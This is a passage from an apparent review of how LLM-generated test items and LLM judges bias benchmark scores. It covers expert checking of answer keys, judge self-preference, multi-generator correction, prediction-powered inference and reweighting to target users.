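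Reviewers corrected answer keys but left most of GPT-4 Turbo's choice of topics in place. They could delete a question on a poor topic, but they had no way to notice topics that GPT-4 Turbo had left out. They also did not correct the balance between topics. Of the 345 knowledge points, 12 supply 43% of the questions because their source texts are long, and all 12 are on web technology and programming.

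GPT-4 Turbo was also one of the 12 models tested, and came fourth with 83.9%, against 85.4% for GPT-4o in first place. Wang and colleagues argue that writing the questions gave it no unfair advantage, because experts traced each of 500 sampled questions to a passage in the source texts. This makes it unlikely that GPT-4 Turbo wrote questions from memory, but it could still have picked the passages it knew best. In a second check, four models listed the topics in the texts for three knowledge points, and their lists were similar, so GPT-4 Turbo's choices were probably not peculiar to it. However, three points out of 345 is a small sample, and no expert made a list for comparison.

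### Reviewing only what models flag

*CyberMetric* used a less labour-intensive procedure. GPT-4, GPT-4o and Mixtral checked the answer keys of 10,470 questions written by GPT-3.5, and experts examined only the questions these models flagged. This phase still took more than 200 hours. The experts found questions with several correct answers, references to tables that the reader could not see, and outdated keys, such as one naming Apache as the dominant web server. They also found false statements in reputable sources, which a check against the source text would have missed. The developers estimate that 2–3% of the finished set is still faulty.

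They do not describe a sample behind this estimate. If the questions had started with the same share of bad answer keys as CSEBenchmark's, flagging would have had to catch about two-thirds of those to leave 2–3%. Single models from that period did much worse on a similar task. In *Are We Done with MMLU?*, Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024) asked models to find the faulty questions in MMLU. GPT-4o found 20% to 38% of them, depending on the prompt. Claude 3 Opus found 84% when it also received passages from a search, but its low overall score implies that most of its flags were false alarms. Three models together should catch more than one, and today's models should do better than those of 2024.

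Flagging systematically misses the mistakes that the models share. A model flags a key only if it disagrees with it, so the experts never see a wrong key that all three models accept. The results of Kim and colleagues suggest that such shared mistakes are common. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) measured the same problem in grading. Jev, another kind of grading model, made 92 errors on medical responses. Three language models repeated these errors in 55.8% of their verdicts, compared with 27.5% if their mistakes had been independent.

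Sending a question to experts whenever even one model disagrees with the answer key would help. On the test in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, fewer than 2% of the questions were answered incorrectly by all 15 models, so at least one model would usually have disagreed with a shared mistake. This approach would also produce many false alarms, because even the best model disagreed with about one key in ten.

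Flagging can also favour the models that do it. When these models reject a wrong key, experts repair or remove the question, but when they accept one, the question stays in the test and they score a point on it. The three flagging models, or closely related ones, took the first three places on the 500-question and 2,000-question versions of *CyberMetric*. This is only weak evidence of an advantage, because the two OpenAI models would probably have led anyway.

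Human reviewers are useful partly because their mistakes should be less like a model's. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions correlated with one another at 0.74 to 0.82, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 among people in earlier research. The contrast is probably exaggerated, because all sensible forecasters are wrong in the same direction when an unlikely event happens, and the human figures come from different questions.

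### Human reference answers for judge models

With free-text questions, people's most valuable contribution may be the reference answer. For *No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025), financial professionals wrote 160 business and finance questions with full answers. The researchers added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench, an existing test whose reference answers GPT-4 had written. Fifteen of those answers were wrong or reached the right result by invalid reasoning, so the researchers rewrote them.

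Six models answered all 200 questions, and three people marked each response as correct or incorrect. Five of the models then acted as judges. In one task, a judge was given a correct and an incorrect response and had to pick the correct one. It did this with no reference answer, with its own answer as the reference, or with a human one. The table gives the judges' agreement with the human verdicts on questions the judge had answered incorrectly, measured by Cohen's κ, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance.

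| Judge | No reference | Its own answer | Human reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.92 |
| Phi-4 | −0.08 | −0.08 | 0.75 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.63 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.56 |

On questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly, the corresponding figures were 0.78, 0.86 and 0.92. A judge that can answer a question correctly needs little help, but one that can't tends to reward responses that share its mistake, and using its own answer as the reference makes this worse. Human references also reduced self-preference. Taken together, the judges passed wrong responses more often when the responses were their own, and the gap was largest when they had no reference or one they had written themselves.

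The answers mattered mainly because they were correct. On questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly, the average κ across the judges was 0.61 when they were given its human-verified answers, compared with 0.69 for human-written references, 0.46 for no reference and 0.21 for deliberately wrong references. Krumdick and colleagues conclude that checking a model's answers is enough, but this works only for questions the model gets right. GPT-4o failed about a third of the finance questions, and a person would have to write or correct the answers to those. The researchers also warn that using a model's own answers as references can increase its self-preference.

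A judge model can misgrade an answer even when the reference is correct. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) found that judges often failed to follow a reference answer that contradicted what they had learned in training. An expert who corrects a widespread error writes this kind of reference. But the references in that experiment were artificial and often implausible. GPT-4o's κ of 0.83 comes from real expert answers to questions it had got wrong, so judges seem to follow sensible corrections most of the time.

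Reference answers are also less suitable for open questions. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), a reference answer raised a judge's balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on right and wrong answers, from 0.645 to 0.919. When the task was to find errors in summaries, where many texts are acceptable, the reference led the judge to mark correct sentences as errors more often, although the increase was significant under only one of two scoring methods. For a technical test, a reference should therefore help most with questions that have one right answer, such as the value of a timer.

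### Questions that experts wrote freely

TutorEval, a test of how well models explain science textbooks, contrasts with CSEBenchmark because experts decided what to ask. In *Language Models as Science Tutors*, Chevalier, Geng and colleagues (2024) gave chapters to 17 researchers with teaching experience and asked only for questions that students might ask a teacher. The researchers wrote 834 questions and the key points that a good answer should cover.

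These questions differ from those a generator produces from passages. The chapter contains the answer to only 308 of them, so 63% need outside knowledge, whereas experts found a source passage for every CSEBenchmark question they traced. The set also includes 113 misleading questions. One asks whether the work done by a force is simply the integral of the force along a path, when, according to the key points, only the component in the direction of motion counts. A test made from true statements in a document would rarely check whether a model corrects a confused student.

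GPT-4 still graded the responses, using the experts' key points. For four models, the experts also graded the same responses without knowing which model had written them. On correctness, GPT-4 led a small tutor model from the same project by 24 points under the experts' grades and by 35 under its own. The wider gap is not clear evidence of self-preference, because GPT-4 was a stricter grader overall and so took more points from weak answers. It deducted 83% more than the experts did from its own responses and 56% more from the tutor model's. Removing the key points lowered the correlation between GPT-4's grades and the experts' from 0.60 to 0.57, so on average the key points helped only a little. Chevalier and colleagues report that they were more important when GPT-4 graded its own responses.

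Writing items from scratch is slow. The finance questions took about an hour each to create, clean and verify, compared with about four minutes to review and correct a CSEBenchmark question. At an hour per item, one expert working full-time would need about eight months to produce the roughly 1,450 human items needed to detect a five-point advantage for the generator.

### Wrong keys in human-made tests

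People wrote or collected the questions in MMLU and Humanity's Last Exam, two of the best-known general tests, and both contain many errors. Students collected MMLU's questions from freely available online sources. Fourteen experts re-examined 100 questions in each of its 57 subjects for Gema and colleagues, who estimate that 6.49% of the whole test is faulty. That is close to the share of answer keys that were bad in CSEBenchmark before its review (7.2%), although the MMLU figure also includes unclear questions. In virology, 57% of the sampled questions were faulty, and about three in ten had a wrong key. Many of the errors probably arose when the compilers copied the questions.

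Gema and colleagues also report large changes in rankings after they removed the faulty questions. Llama 3.1 405B rose from 16th to first in virology, but only 43 virology questions were left, and one question separated first place from fifth. Another reported change cannot be due to faulty questions. GPT-4's score on human sexuality fell from 91% to 43%, which would be possible only if at least 84% of the questions had been faulty. The error rates are therefore better evidence than the new rankings. The audit did not replace MMLU's answer keys.

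The 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam are much harder, and so are their keys to verify. Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HLE-Verified*, used experts and language models to check them. They accepted 668 unchanged and revised 1,143, and could not settle whether the remaining 689 were valid. This does not mean that 1,143 keys were wrong, because many of the revisions affected only the published explanation. GPT-5.2 gained 38.0 points on the questions whose wording or answer had changed, and 9.95 points on the full text-only set, so these questions made up about

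9.95 ÷ 38.04 = 0.26

or a quarter of that set. All the models gained about 8 to 12 points on the full set, and none overtook another. The errors had lowered the scores much more than they had distorted the ranking.

GPT-5.2 got 52% of the repaired questions right, but only about 40% of the others. This could be because the exam's organisers accepted only questions that leading models had failed, so an easy question with a wrong answer key could pass as a hard one. Alternatively, the repairs may have moved the keys towards models' answers, since models contributed checks and could propose corrections, although experts made the final decisions.

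### Experts who disagree

Two experts may not give the same answer or the same grade. For *QuArch* (2025), a test on computer architecture, two experts judged each of 925 free-text responses, and a third settled the 84 disagreements. The first two agreed on 91% of responses, about as often as a judge model agreed with the experts' final verdicts (89%). In the finance and MT-Bench experiment, all three annotators agreed on only 54% of the responses. Krumdick and colleagues excluded the 14% without a clear majority, so their agreement figures cover the easier cases.

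Human examiners can disagree extremely when a grade depends on one detail. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) includes a Thai bar exam answer that three examiners scored 1, 7 and 8 points. The examiner who gave 1 point considered one missing legal provision decisive. Three language models scored the same answer between 5.5 and 6 points, but their closer agreement does not make them more accurate. This is only one example, and such large gaps may be rare.

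Even auditors differ over what counts as a fault. When three annotators checked the same MMLU questions, their agreement (κ) on whether a question was faulty ranged from 0.64 in human sexuality to 1.0 in formal logic. Such disagreement cannot be measured in a test with only one expert per question.

### Familiar questions and narrow samples

Published exam questions are prone to contamination, which made the human benchmark in *SILENCER* less reliable for individual models. In MMLU's formal logic and professional law subjects, models did at least as well on faulty questions as on sound ones. Gema and colleagues suggest that the models may have memorised the wrong answer keys. A simpler explanation for law is that many of the questions assume American law without saying so, and a model that makes the same assumption can match the key without having seen the question.

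People also write about what they know. Mathematics and computer science make up 68% of TutorEval, while the life sciences have just 40 questions. MMLU refers to "the Latino population" without specifying the United States. CSEBenchmark's subjects came from public career guides, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that these may neglect areas such as hardware security. None of these papers tests whether a broader sample would change how models rank, so the size of this problem is unknown.

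### Annotators who use a model

If annotators copy their answers from GPT-4, the answer key is still circular even though it is labelled as human. *CyberMetric* provides a little evidence that people do this. Thirty volunteers agreed to answer its 80-question version without help. Two beginners with no cybersecurity experience scored 87.5% and 83.75%, while the other beginners averaged about 47%. Of the pair's wrong answers, 92% matched those of GPT-3.5, and both admitted having used it.

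The researchers noticed because such high scores were implausible for beginners. An expert doing the same would have been much harder to catch, since the best honest participant scored 88.75%. These volunteers were taking a test rather than writing one, and none of the specialised test sets discussed here includes a measurement of how often its annotators consulted a model. Krumdick and colleagues barred chatbots when their annotators graded responses, but the ban alone does not establish whether annotators complied.

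A reviewer can also bring in the model's view without consulting the model, by accepting a fluent proposed answer too easily. Gill and colleagues' reviewers slightly preferred some generated edits, which shows that generated text can appeal to experts but not that it misleads them. Measuring the effect would require an experiment in which a random half of the reviewers see the proposed answer and the other half answer first. None of the studies described here did this. Until someone does, CSEBenchmark's procedure, in which experts answer before comparing, is the safer choice.

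### What the label should specify

The term "human-annotated" is informative only alongside what people did, how many items they did it for, and what they could see at the time. For CSEBenchmark, for example, people chose the knowledge points and source texts, and GPT-4 Turbo chose the topics and wrote the items. Experts then answered every question without the source text and replaced 384 answer keys, and a language model wrote new wrong options for 514 questions. From these details, a reader can tell that wrong keys are probably rare and that GPT-4 Turbo still largely determined the topics.

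Even for this well-documented review, we don't know how often the annotators' first answers differed from the keys or whether the annotators could use a chatbot. The rate of disagreement would show how much depended on the senior expert's judgement, and knowing about chatbot use would help show whether the human answers were independent of the models being tested. For free-text questions, the description should also include who wrote the reference answers and how often two experts, grading separately, gave the same verdict.

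## Ways to reduce and correct the bias

Some corrections need little or no expert time. For example, one test can include questions from several generators. Other methods leave the items unchanged and use a small number of human grades to correct the score.

### Correcting generators with one another

Yuan and colleagues designed SILENCER to cancel self-bias without human annotation. Several generators write tests for the same task, in four steps.

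1. The generators merge their topic lists. Each one lists the attributes a question can have, such as its subject or the number of reasoning steps, with possible values for each. Every generator then receives all the lists, drops attributes that don't suit the task, merges duplicates and fills gaps. It writes its questions from the merged list, which weakens its preference for certain topics.
2. They paraphrase one another's questions. For each question, the method picks a generator at random to reword it without changing its meaning or its key.
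3. They recheck the keys. All the generators answer each question, and the one that wrote it reads their answers and reasoning before settling on a key.
4. The method combines the tests and takes more items from generators whose tests agree with the rest.

For the last step, let xᵢⱼ be the relative score of model i on generator j's test, and αⱼ the share of the combined test that comes from generator j. With T generators, every share starts at 1/T. The method calculates each model's score on the combined test,

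x̄ᵢ = α₁xᵢ₁ + α₂xᵢ₂ + … + α_T xᵢ_T

and then rⱼ, the correlation between the models' scores on generator j's test and their combined scores. The new shares are

new αⱼ = [max(0, rⱼ) + ε] ÷ Σₖ [max(0, rₖ) + ε]

where ε is one millionth and keeps every share above zero. The two calculations repeat until the shares stop changing. If three generators ended with correlations of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.40, a test of 300 items would contain about 127, 120 and 53 of their items.

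The rule assumes that a more self-biased generator writes a test that agrees less with the others. This held fairly well for the seven generators, since those with smaller shares tended to have more self-bias (a correlation of 0.861). The correlation was lower for two alternatives, at 0.530 for weighting by the inverse of the estimated self-bias and 0.343 for weighting by accuracy.

Yuan and colleagues report that, on average across three tasks and two ways of generating questions, self-bias fell from 0.113 to 0.009 and the correlation with human tests rose from 0.655 to 0.833. The method used about 30% more tokens than ordinary generation.

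### Combining does most of the work

The researchers measured how much self-bias remained in tests made with BenchMaker as they added each part of the method. The test size stayed the same throughout.

| Version | Mathematics | Language understanding | Commonsense reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| One generator | 0.121 | 0.080 | 0.110 |
| With merged topics, paraphrasing and rechecked keys | 0.100 | 0.052 | 0.093 |
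| Generators combined in equal shares | 0.022 | 0.008 | 0.018 |
| Generators combined in weighted shares | 0.014 | 0.001 | 0.005 |

Combining the tests in equal shares accounted for 56% to 74% of the total drop. The three steps that change individual items accounted for 16% to 36%, and the weighting for 7% to 12%. These percentages depend on the order in which the parts were added. The researchers did not try combining the unmodified tests.

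Combining works mainly by dilution. If seven generators contribute equally, each model wrote only a seventh of the items. But part of the drop comes from how self-bias is defined, as a comparison with reference models that include the other generators. These gain an advantage on their own items too, which raises the average that each model has to beat. If an average self-bias of b on a model's own test costs all the other reference models equally, the self-bias left on the combined test is

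(b ÷ T) × (R − T) ÷ (R − 1)

where R is the number of reference models, including all T generators. Yuan and colleagues drew their reference models from a set of 16. With R = 16 and the 0.100 from the mathematics column, the formula comes very close to the figures they report for different numbers of generators:

| Generators | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formula | 0.029 | 0.020 | 0.015 | 0.011 | 0.009 |
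| Reported, equal shares | 0.031 | 0.020 | 0.015 | 0.011 | 0.008 |

If every reference model also generated items, the formula would give zero for any b. But a specialised model has usually written none of the items. Under the same assumptions, a generator leads an equally good model that wrote no items by (b ÷ T) × R ÷ (R − 1). With a reference average of 70%, that is about 2.5 points for three generators and 1.1 points for seven. Combining generators therefore helps a specialised model, but less than the near-zero self-bias suggests.

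Weighting is hardly worth doing with few generators. With three, it lowered self-bias only from 0.031 to 0.030, because each correlation is calculated from the scores of three models.

### Errors that all the generators share

Suppose most of the generators learned the value of a timer from an outdated standard. When they recheck the answer key, they confirm the wrong value. If one generator learned the new value, its test agrees less with the others and so gets less weight. The measured self-bias could still be zero, because it compares the generators with one another and nearly all of them benefit from the same mistake. As with other shared errors, a specialised model that has learned the right answer is penalised, and adding more generators that make the same mistake does not reduce the penalty.

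Rechecking removed few wrong answer keys. By o3-mini's estimate, Claude 3.5 Haiku's keys improved most, from 83.3% to 88.4% correct, but Gemini 2.0 Flash's got slightly worse. The models may share the remaining errors, or the generators may have repeated their original answers. Either way, removing these errors requires a source other than these models, such as the current standard or an expert who answers before seeing the key.

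### Choosing the most varied texts

A developer with only one generator can have it write more items than the test needs and keep the most varied ones. *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* tests this with a similarity measure called chrF, which counts the short character sequences that two texts have in common. For each text, Xu and colleagues averaged the chrF scores against the five most similar texts by the same model. A high average means the model's texts were repetitive.

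From each model's 200 texts, they took the 50 with the highest averages, the 50 with the lowest, and a random 50. The independent scoring network graded the translations, so the bias came only from writing the texts. The figures are averages for translation from Aymara and Bemba into English, and negative numbers again mean that a model favours itself.

| Texts | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4.1 | Claude Opus 4 |
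|---|---|---|---|
| 50 most repetitive | −0.240 | −0.296 | −0.205 |
| 50 at random | −0.207 | −0.240 | −0.053 |
| 50 most varied | −0.170 | −0.195 | +0.045 |

Filtering removed only about a fifth of the bias for Gemini and GPT-4.1 compared with the random subset, which is roughly what a developer would get without filtering. Xu and colleagues describe the effect as more modest for Claude, but their figures show the largest change for Claude, whose bias disappeared.

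The filter helped less when each model also graded the translations. For Gemini, the bias shrank from −0.400 on the most repetitive texts to −0.250 on the most varied. For Claude, it shrank from −0.685 to −0.600, and the change for GPT-4.1 was not significant. One would expect this if most of the combined bias comes from grading, which the filter doesn't affect.

The filter may also work less well for technical questions than for translation texts. Good questions about one protocol share many terms, so a character-based filter could discard them and keep odd ones. Rewording the questions with a second model avoids this, but Xu and colleagues warn that it can add the second model's tendencies.

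### Correcting machine grades with a few human ones

Instead of trying to make a judge model unbiased, a developer can measure its bias on a small sample and subtract it. Boyeau and colleagues (2024), in *AutoEval Done Right*, do this with a statistical method called prediction-powered inference. The judge grades a model's responses to N questions. People and the judge both grade its responses to another n questions. The corrected score is

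(average machine grade on the N questions) + (average of human grade minus machine grade on the n questions)

Suppose the judge passes 82% of the responses to 5,000 questions. On another 200 questions, the judge passes 83% and human graders pass 76%. The judge's pass rate is therefore 7 points too high, and the corrected score for the 5,000 is 82 − 7 = 75%. This is one point below the human graders' 76% because the judge's pass rate was also one point lower on the 5,000 questions, which suggests that they were slightly harder.

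How precise this estimate is depends on how often the judge and the people disagree about individual responses. Two judges can both pass 83% of the 200 responses and still differ greatly:

| | Judge 1 | Judge 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Judge passes, people fail | 16 | 30 |
| People pass, judge fails | 2 | 16 |
| Standard error of the people's grades alone | 3.0 points | 3.0 points |
| Standard error of the corrected score | 2.1 points | 3.4 points |

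With the first judge, the correction makes the estimate from 200 human grades about as precise as one from 400 human grades alone. With the second, it makes the estimate worse than using the 200 human grades alone. A later version of the method avoids this by multiplying every machine grade in both parts of the formula by a number λ. Setting λ to 0 leaves out the machine grades, and setting it to 1 gives the original formula. The best value for the second judge is about 0.34, which lowers the standard error to 2.9 points. *Adaptive Prediction-Powered AutoEval with Reliability and Efficiency Guarantees* (2025) describes a related method that reverts to human data alone if the machine grades are too inaccurate.

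The method also works for closed questions. The machine grades come from matching responses to the generator's keys, and the human grades come from matching them to experts' keys. In the earlier example with 100 wrong keys, the generator scored 82.5% and its rival 78.0%, although both answered 79.5% of the questions correctly. On average, the correction would lower the generator's score by 3 points and raise the rival's by 1.5. Each model needs its own correction, and with 200 rechecked items the generator's correction would have a standard error of about 2 points.

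The formula is valid only if both samples come from the same population of questions. A developer can't have a judge grade responses to 5,000 generated questions and then measure its bias on 200 questions that people wrote, because the judge may be more lenient on one kind of question. People also can't grade only the responses that a model flags as doubtful, because the judge will make more errors on those. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) notes that most work on the method assumes that earlier grades do not influence the choice of what people grade next.

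For the same reason, prediction-powered inference corrects errors in grading but not bias in the choice of questions. If all 5,200 questions came from GPT-4, 75% is a good estimate of how well the model answers GPT-4's questions. If these are easier than users' questions, the corrected score still overstates how well the model answers users' questions. The corrected score can also be wrong if the human graders trust incorrect reference answers.

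Some corrections use no human grades, such as adjusting for a judge's preference for long answers. These can backfire if longer answers really are better. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) reports such a case, in which GPT-4's ranking of seven answers per question served as the standard, and longer answers tended to rank higher. After the adjustment, the share of the two best answers that the method found fell from 0.58 to 0.52.

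### How much human grading this saves

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved a limit on what any unbiased correction of this kind can save. For pass-or-fail grades, a judge can multiply the value of the human grades by at most

1 ÷ (1 − ρ²)

where ρ is the correlation between the judge's grades and the human grades for one model's responses. They then showed that ρ² cannot exceed one half if the judge agrees with people no more often than the tested model is right. In that case, 200 human grades are worth at most 400, even with unlimited machine grades.

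If a specialised model fails 8% of the questions and the judge misgrades 9% of the responses, the judge makes more mistakes than the model, so its grades carry little information about the model's failure rate. This matters for developers who hope their model has overtaken GPT-4 in its field and want to use GPT-4 as the judge.

Uncorrected grades can reverse the ranking of models that are better than the judge. Suppose the answer key consists of a judge's own answers to yes-or-no questions, and 80% of them are right. Model A is right on 90% of the questions and model B on 95%, and both are right on every question the judge gets right. Where the judge is wrong, a model scores only when it is also wrong. A therefore scores 80 + 10 = 90%, and B scores 80 + 5 = 85%.

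A judge that agrees closely with people can still bias a comparison between models. If it agrees with people on 95% of each model's responses, it could overrate one model by 5 points and underrate another by 5. Without further assumptions, only a gap of more than 10 points in the judge's scores would show which model people would rate higher.

In experiments with models from 2024, Dorner and colleagues found even smaller savings than the theory allows. On MMLU, the savings stayed below a factor of two except when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Using the probabilities that Llama 3.1 405B gave to each answer, instead of only its final choice, always helped. This raised the savings slightly above a factor of two for Llama 3 70B, but not for GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 or Claude 3.5.

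The limit is less strict when judging is easier than answering. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the tested model, the maximum gain rises from two to four. A precise expert-written reference answer might make judging easier in this way, since comparing a response with "300 milliseconds" takes much less knowledge than recalling the value.

Developers usually want to compare two models, and the savings can then be even smaller. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) shows that the share of human grades saved depends on how well the difference between the machine scores of two systems' responses correlates with the difference between their human scores. The share is about the square of that correlation, so a correlation of 0.4 saves about 16%. On five translation datasets, the best automatic measure saved only 9% to 19%.

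One of these measures gave 14 English-to-German systems average scores that correlated at 0.953 with the human ones, yet it saved only 15.5% of the human grades. High benchmark agreement across many systems is a poor guide to how much a judge helps with a close comparison. When Gao and colleagues calculated 95% confidence intervals from one language-model judge's grades alone, the intervals contained the true difference only about 30% of the time. With the correction, they contained it close to 95% of the time.

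The translation measures date from 2022 and 2023, but newer judges can also save little human annotation on subjective tasks. In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026), GPT-5.2 agreed with 68.34% of human choices between two chatbot answers. If both the model's and the humans' choices are evenly split, this agreement corresponds to a correlation of 0.37 and a saving of about 13% in human annotation. *Valid Inference with Imperfect Synthetic Data* (2025) reports larger gains on social science texts, where adding model-generated data sometimes helped as much as having over 50% more human data.

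A small human sample can also make the usual significance test unreliable. In simulations by Gao and colleagues with few human-graded responses, the test too often found differences that did not exist. For such cases they recommend a permutation test, which compares the observed difference with those that arise when the systems' labels are swapped at random.

### Reweighting to a target population

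Correct grades still leave the question of what the average is an average of. A developer can answer it by stating whose questions the score should represent and weighting the items accordingly. If tₖ is the share of type k among those people's questions, and sₖ the model's score on items of that type, the reweighted score is

t₁s₁ + t₂s₂ + … + tₖsₖ

Suppose a telecommunications company wants a model for its support engineers, and its records show what they ask:

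| Type of question | Items in the test | Share of engineers' questions | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Definitions | 700 | 20% | 90% | 84% |
| Configuration | 200 | 30% | 70% | 74% |
| Fault diagnosis | 100 | 50% | 50% | 62% |
| Pooled score | | | 82.0% | 79.8% |
| Reweighted score | | | 64.0% | 70.0% |

Model A leads on the pooled score because a generator can easily write definition questions, but Model B is better for the engineers. A company that wanted a glossary for new staff could weight the same items differently and choose A.

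Reweighting makes model A's score less precise, raising its standard error from 1.1 to 2.7 points. The 100 fault-diagnosis items account for 86% of the reweighted score's variance, so new items should test fault diagnosis, even if definition items are cheaper to generate.

Test items should be weighted by features of what users ask, such as the topic, the type of task or the number of documents needed. They can't be weighted by whether they were generated or human-written, because users don't ask generated questions. Reweighting can't correct for question types missing from the test. It also assumes that the test's items resemble users' questions of the same type. A generated fault-diagnosis question may state the symptom clearly and need one document, while an engineer's question may be vague and need three. The developer has to check this assumption with some human-written items of each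 type.

Reweighting and prediction-powered inference work well together. The developer corrects the machine grades separately for each type of question and then applies the weights. This also protects against a judge that is lenient on explanations but strict on numbers. The limit on savings still applies. Dorner and colleagues found that for leading models, the correction rarely more than doubled the value of the human grades, even when applied within groups.

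### Building the test in order

Many of these problems are easier to prevent than to correct, but only if the developer acts before training the model and generating the items.

1. Set aside source documents for the test before training begins. This guards against contamination, and against a score that measures memory of particular documents. The split should be by document, to keep questions from one passage together. If a document is too important to leave out of training, the developer can score its questions separately. Documents published after the base model's training are safest, since the developer can't control what that model has already read.

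2. Choose a generator unrelated to the tested models. It should not be the teacher model, come from the specialised model's base family, or appear in the ranking. This addresses self-bias from wrong keys, topics and wording, as well as mistakes passed on in training. The judge needs the same independence, to avoid self-preference and preference leakage. If every strong model is related to something in the comparison, several generators with equal shares are the next best choice. Even an unrelated generator shares errors with other models, so experts should answer a random sample of its questions before seeing the keys.

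3. Record the provenance of every item when it enters the test. The label should name the source document, the model or person behind the topic, question, wrong options and key, and anyone who checked the item. Labels don't remove any bias, but without them nobody can measure one later. They also matter when new models appear, because a generator that was unrelated to the first models tested may be the teacher of the next one.

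4. Have experts write a private subset, starting from real users' questions and without seeing the generated items. This counters the generator's choice of topics, its wording and its tendency to write questions that one passage can answer. Keeping the subset private guards against contamination, though only partly, because testing a hosted model sends the questions to the company that runs it.

5. Report scores by provenance, with the number of items and a standard error for each. This exposes reversals and differences that a pooled score would hide. The interaction test can then show whether models related to the generator do unusually well on its items. If the developer also wants a single number, it should be a reweighted score for a stated group of users.

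Writing private items and checking answer keys take time from the same experts. At an hour per written item and four minutes per checked key, 340 hours would be enough for 300 private items and 600 checked keys. The private items could reveal an advantage for the generator of about 8.5 points or more, and the checked keys could estimate a 7% rate of wrong keys to within about 2 points. A developer with only 40 hours should use them to check all 600 keys, because 40 private items would reveal only an advantage of more than 20 points.
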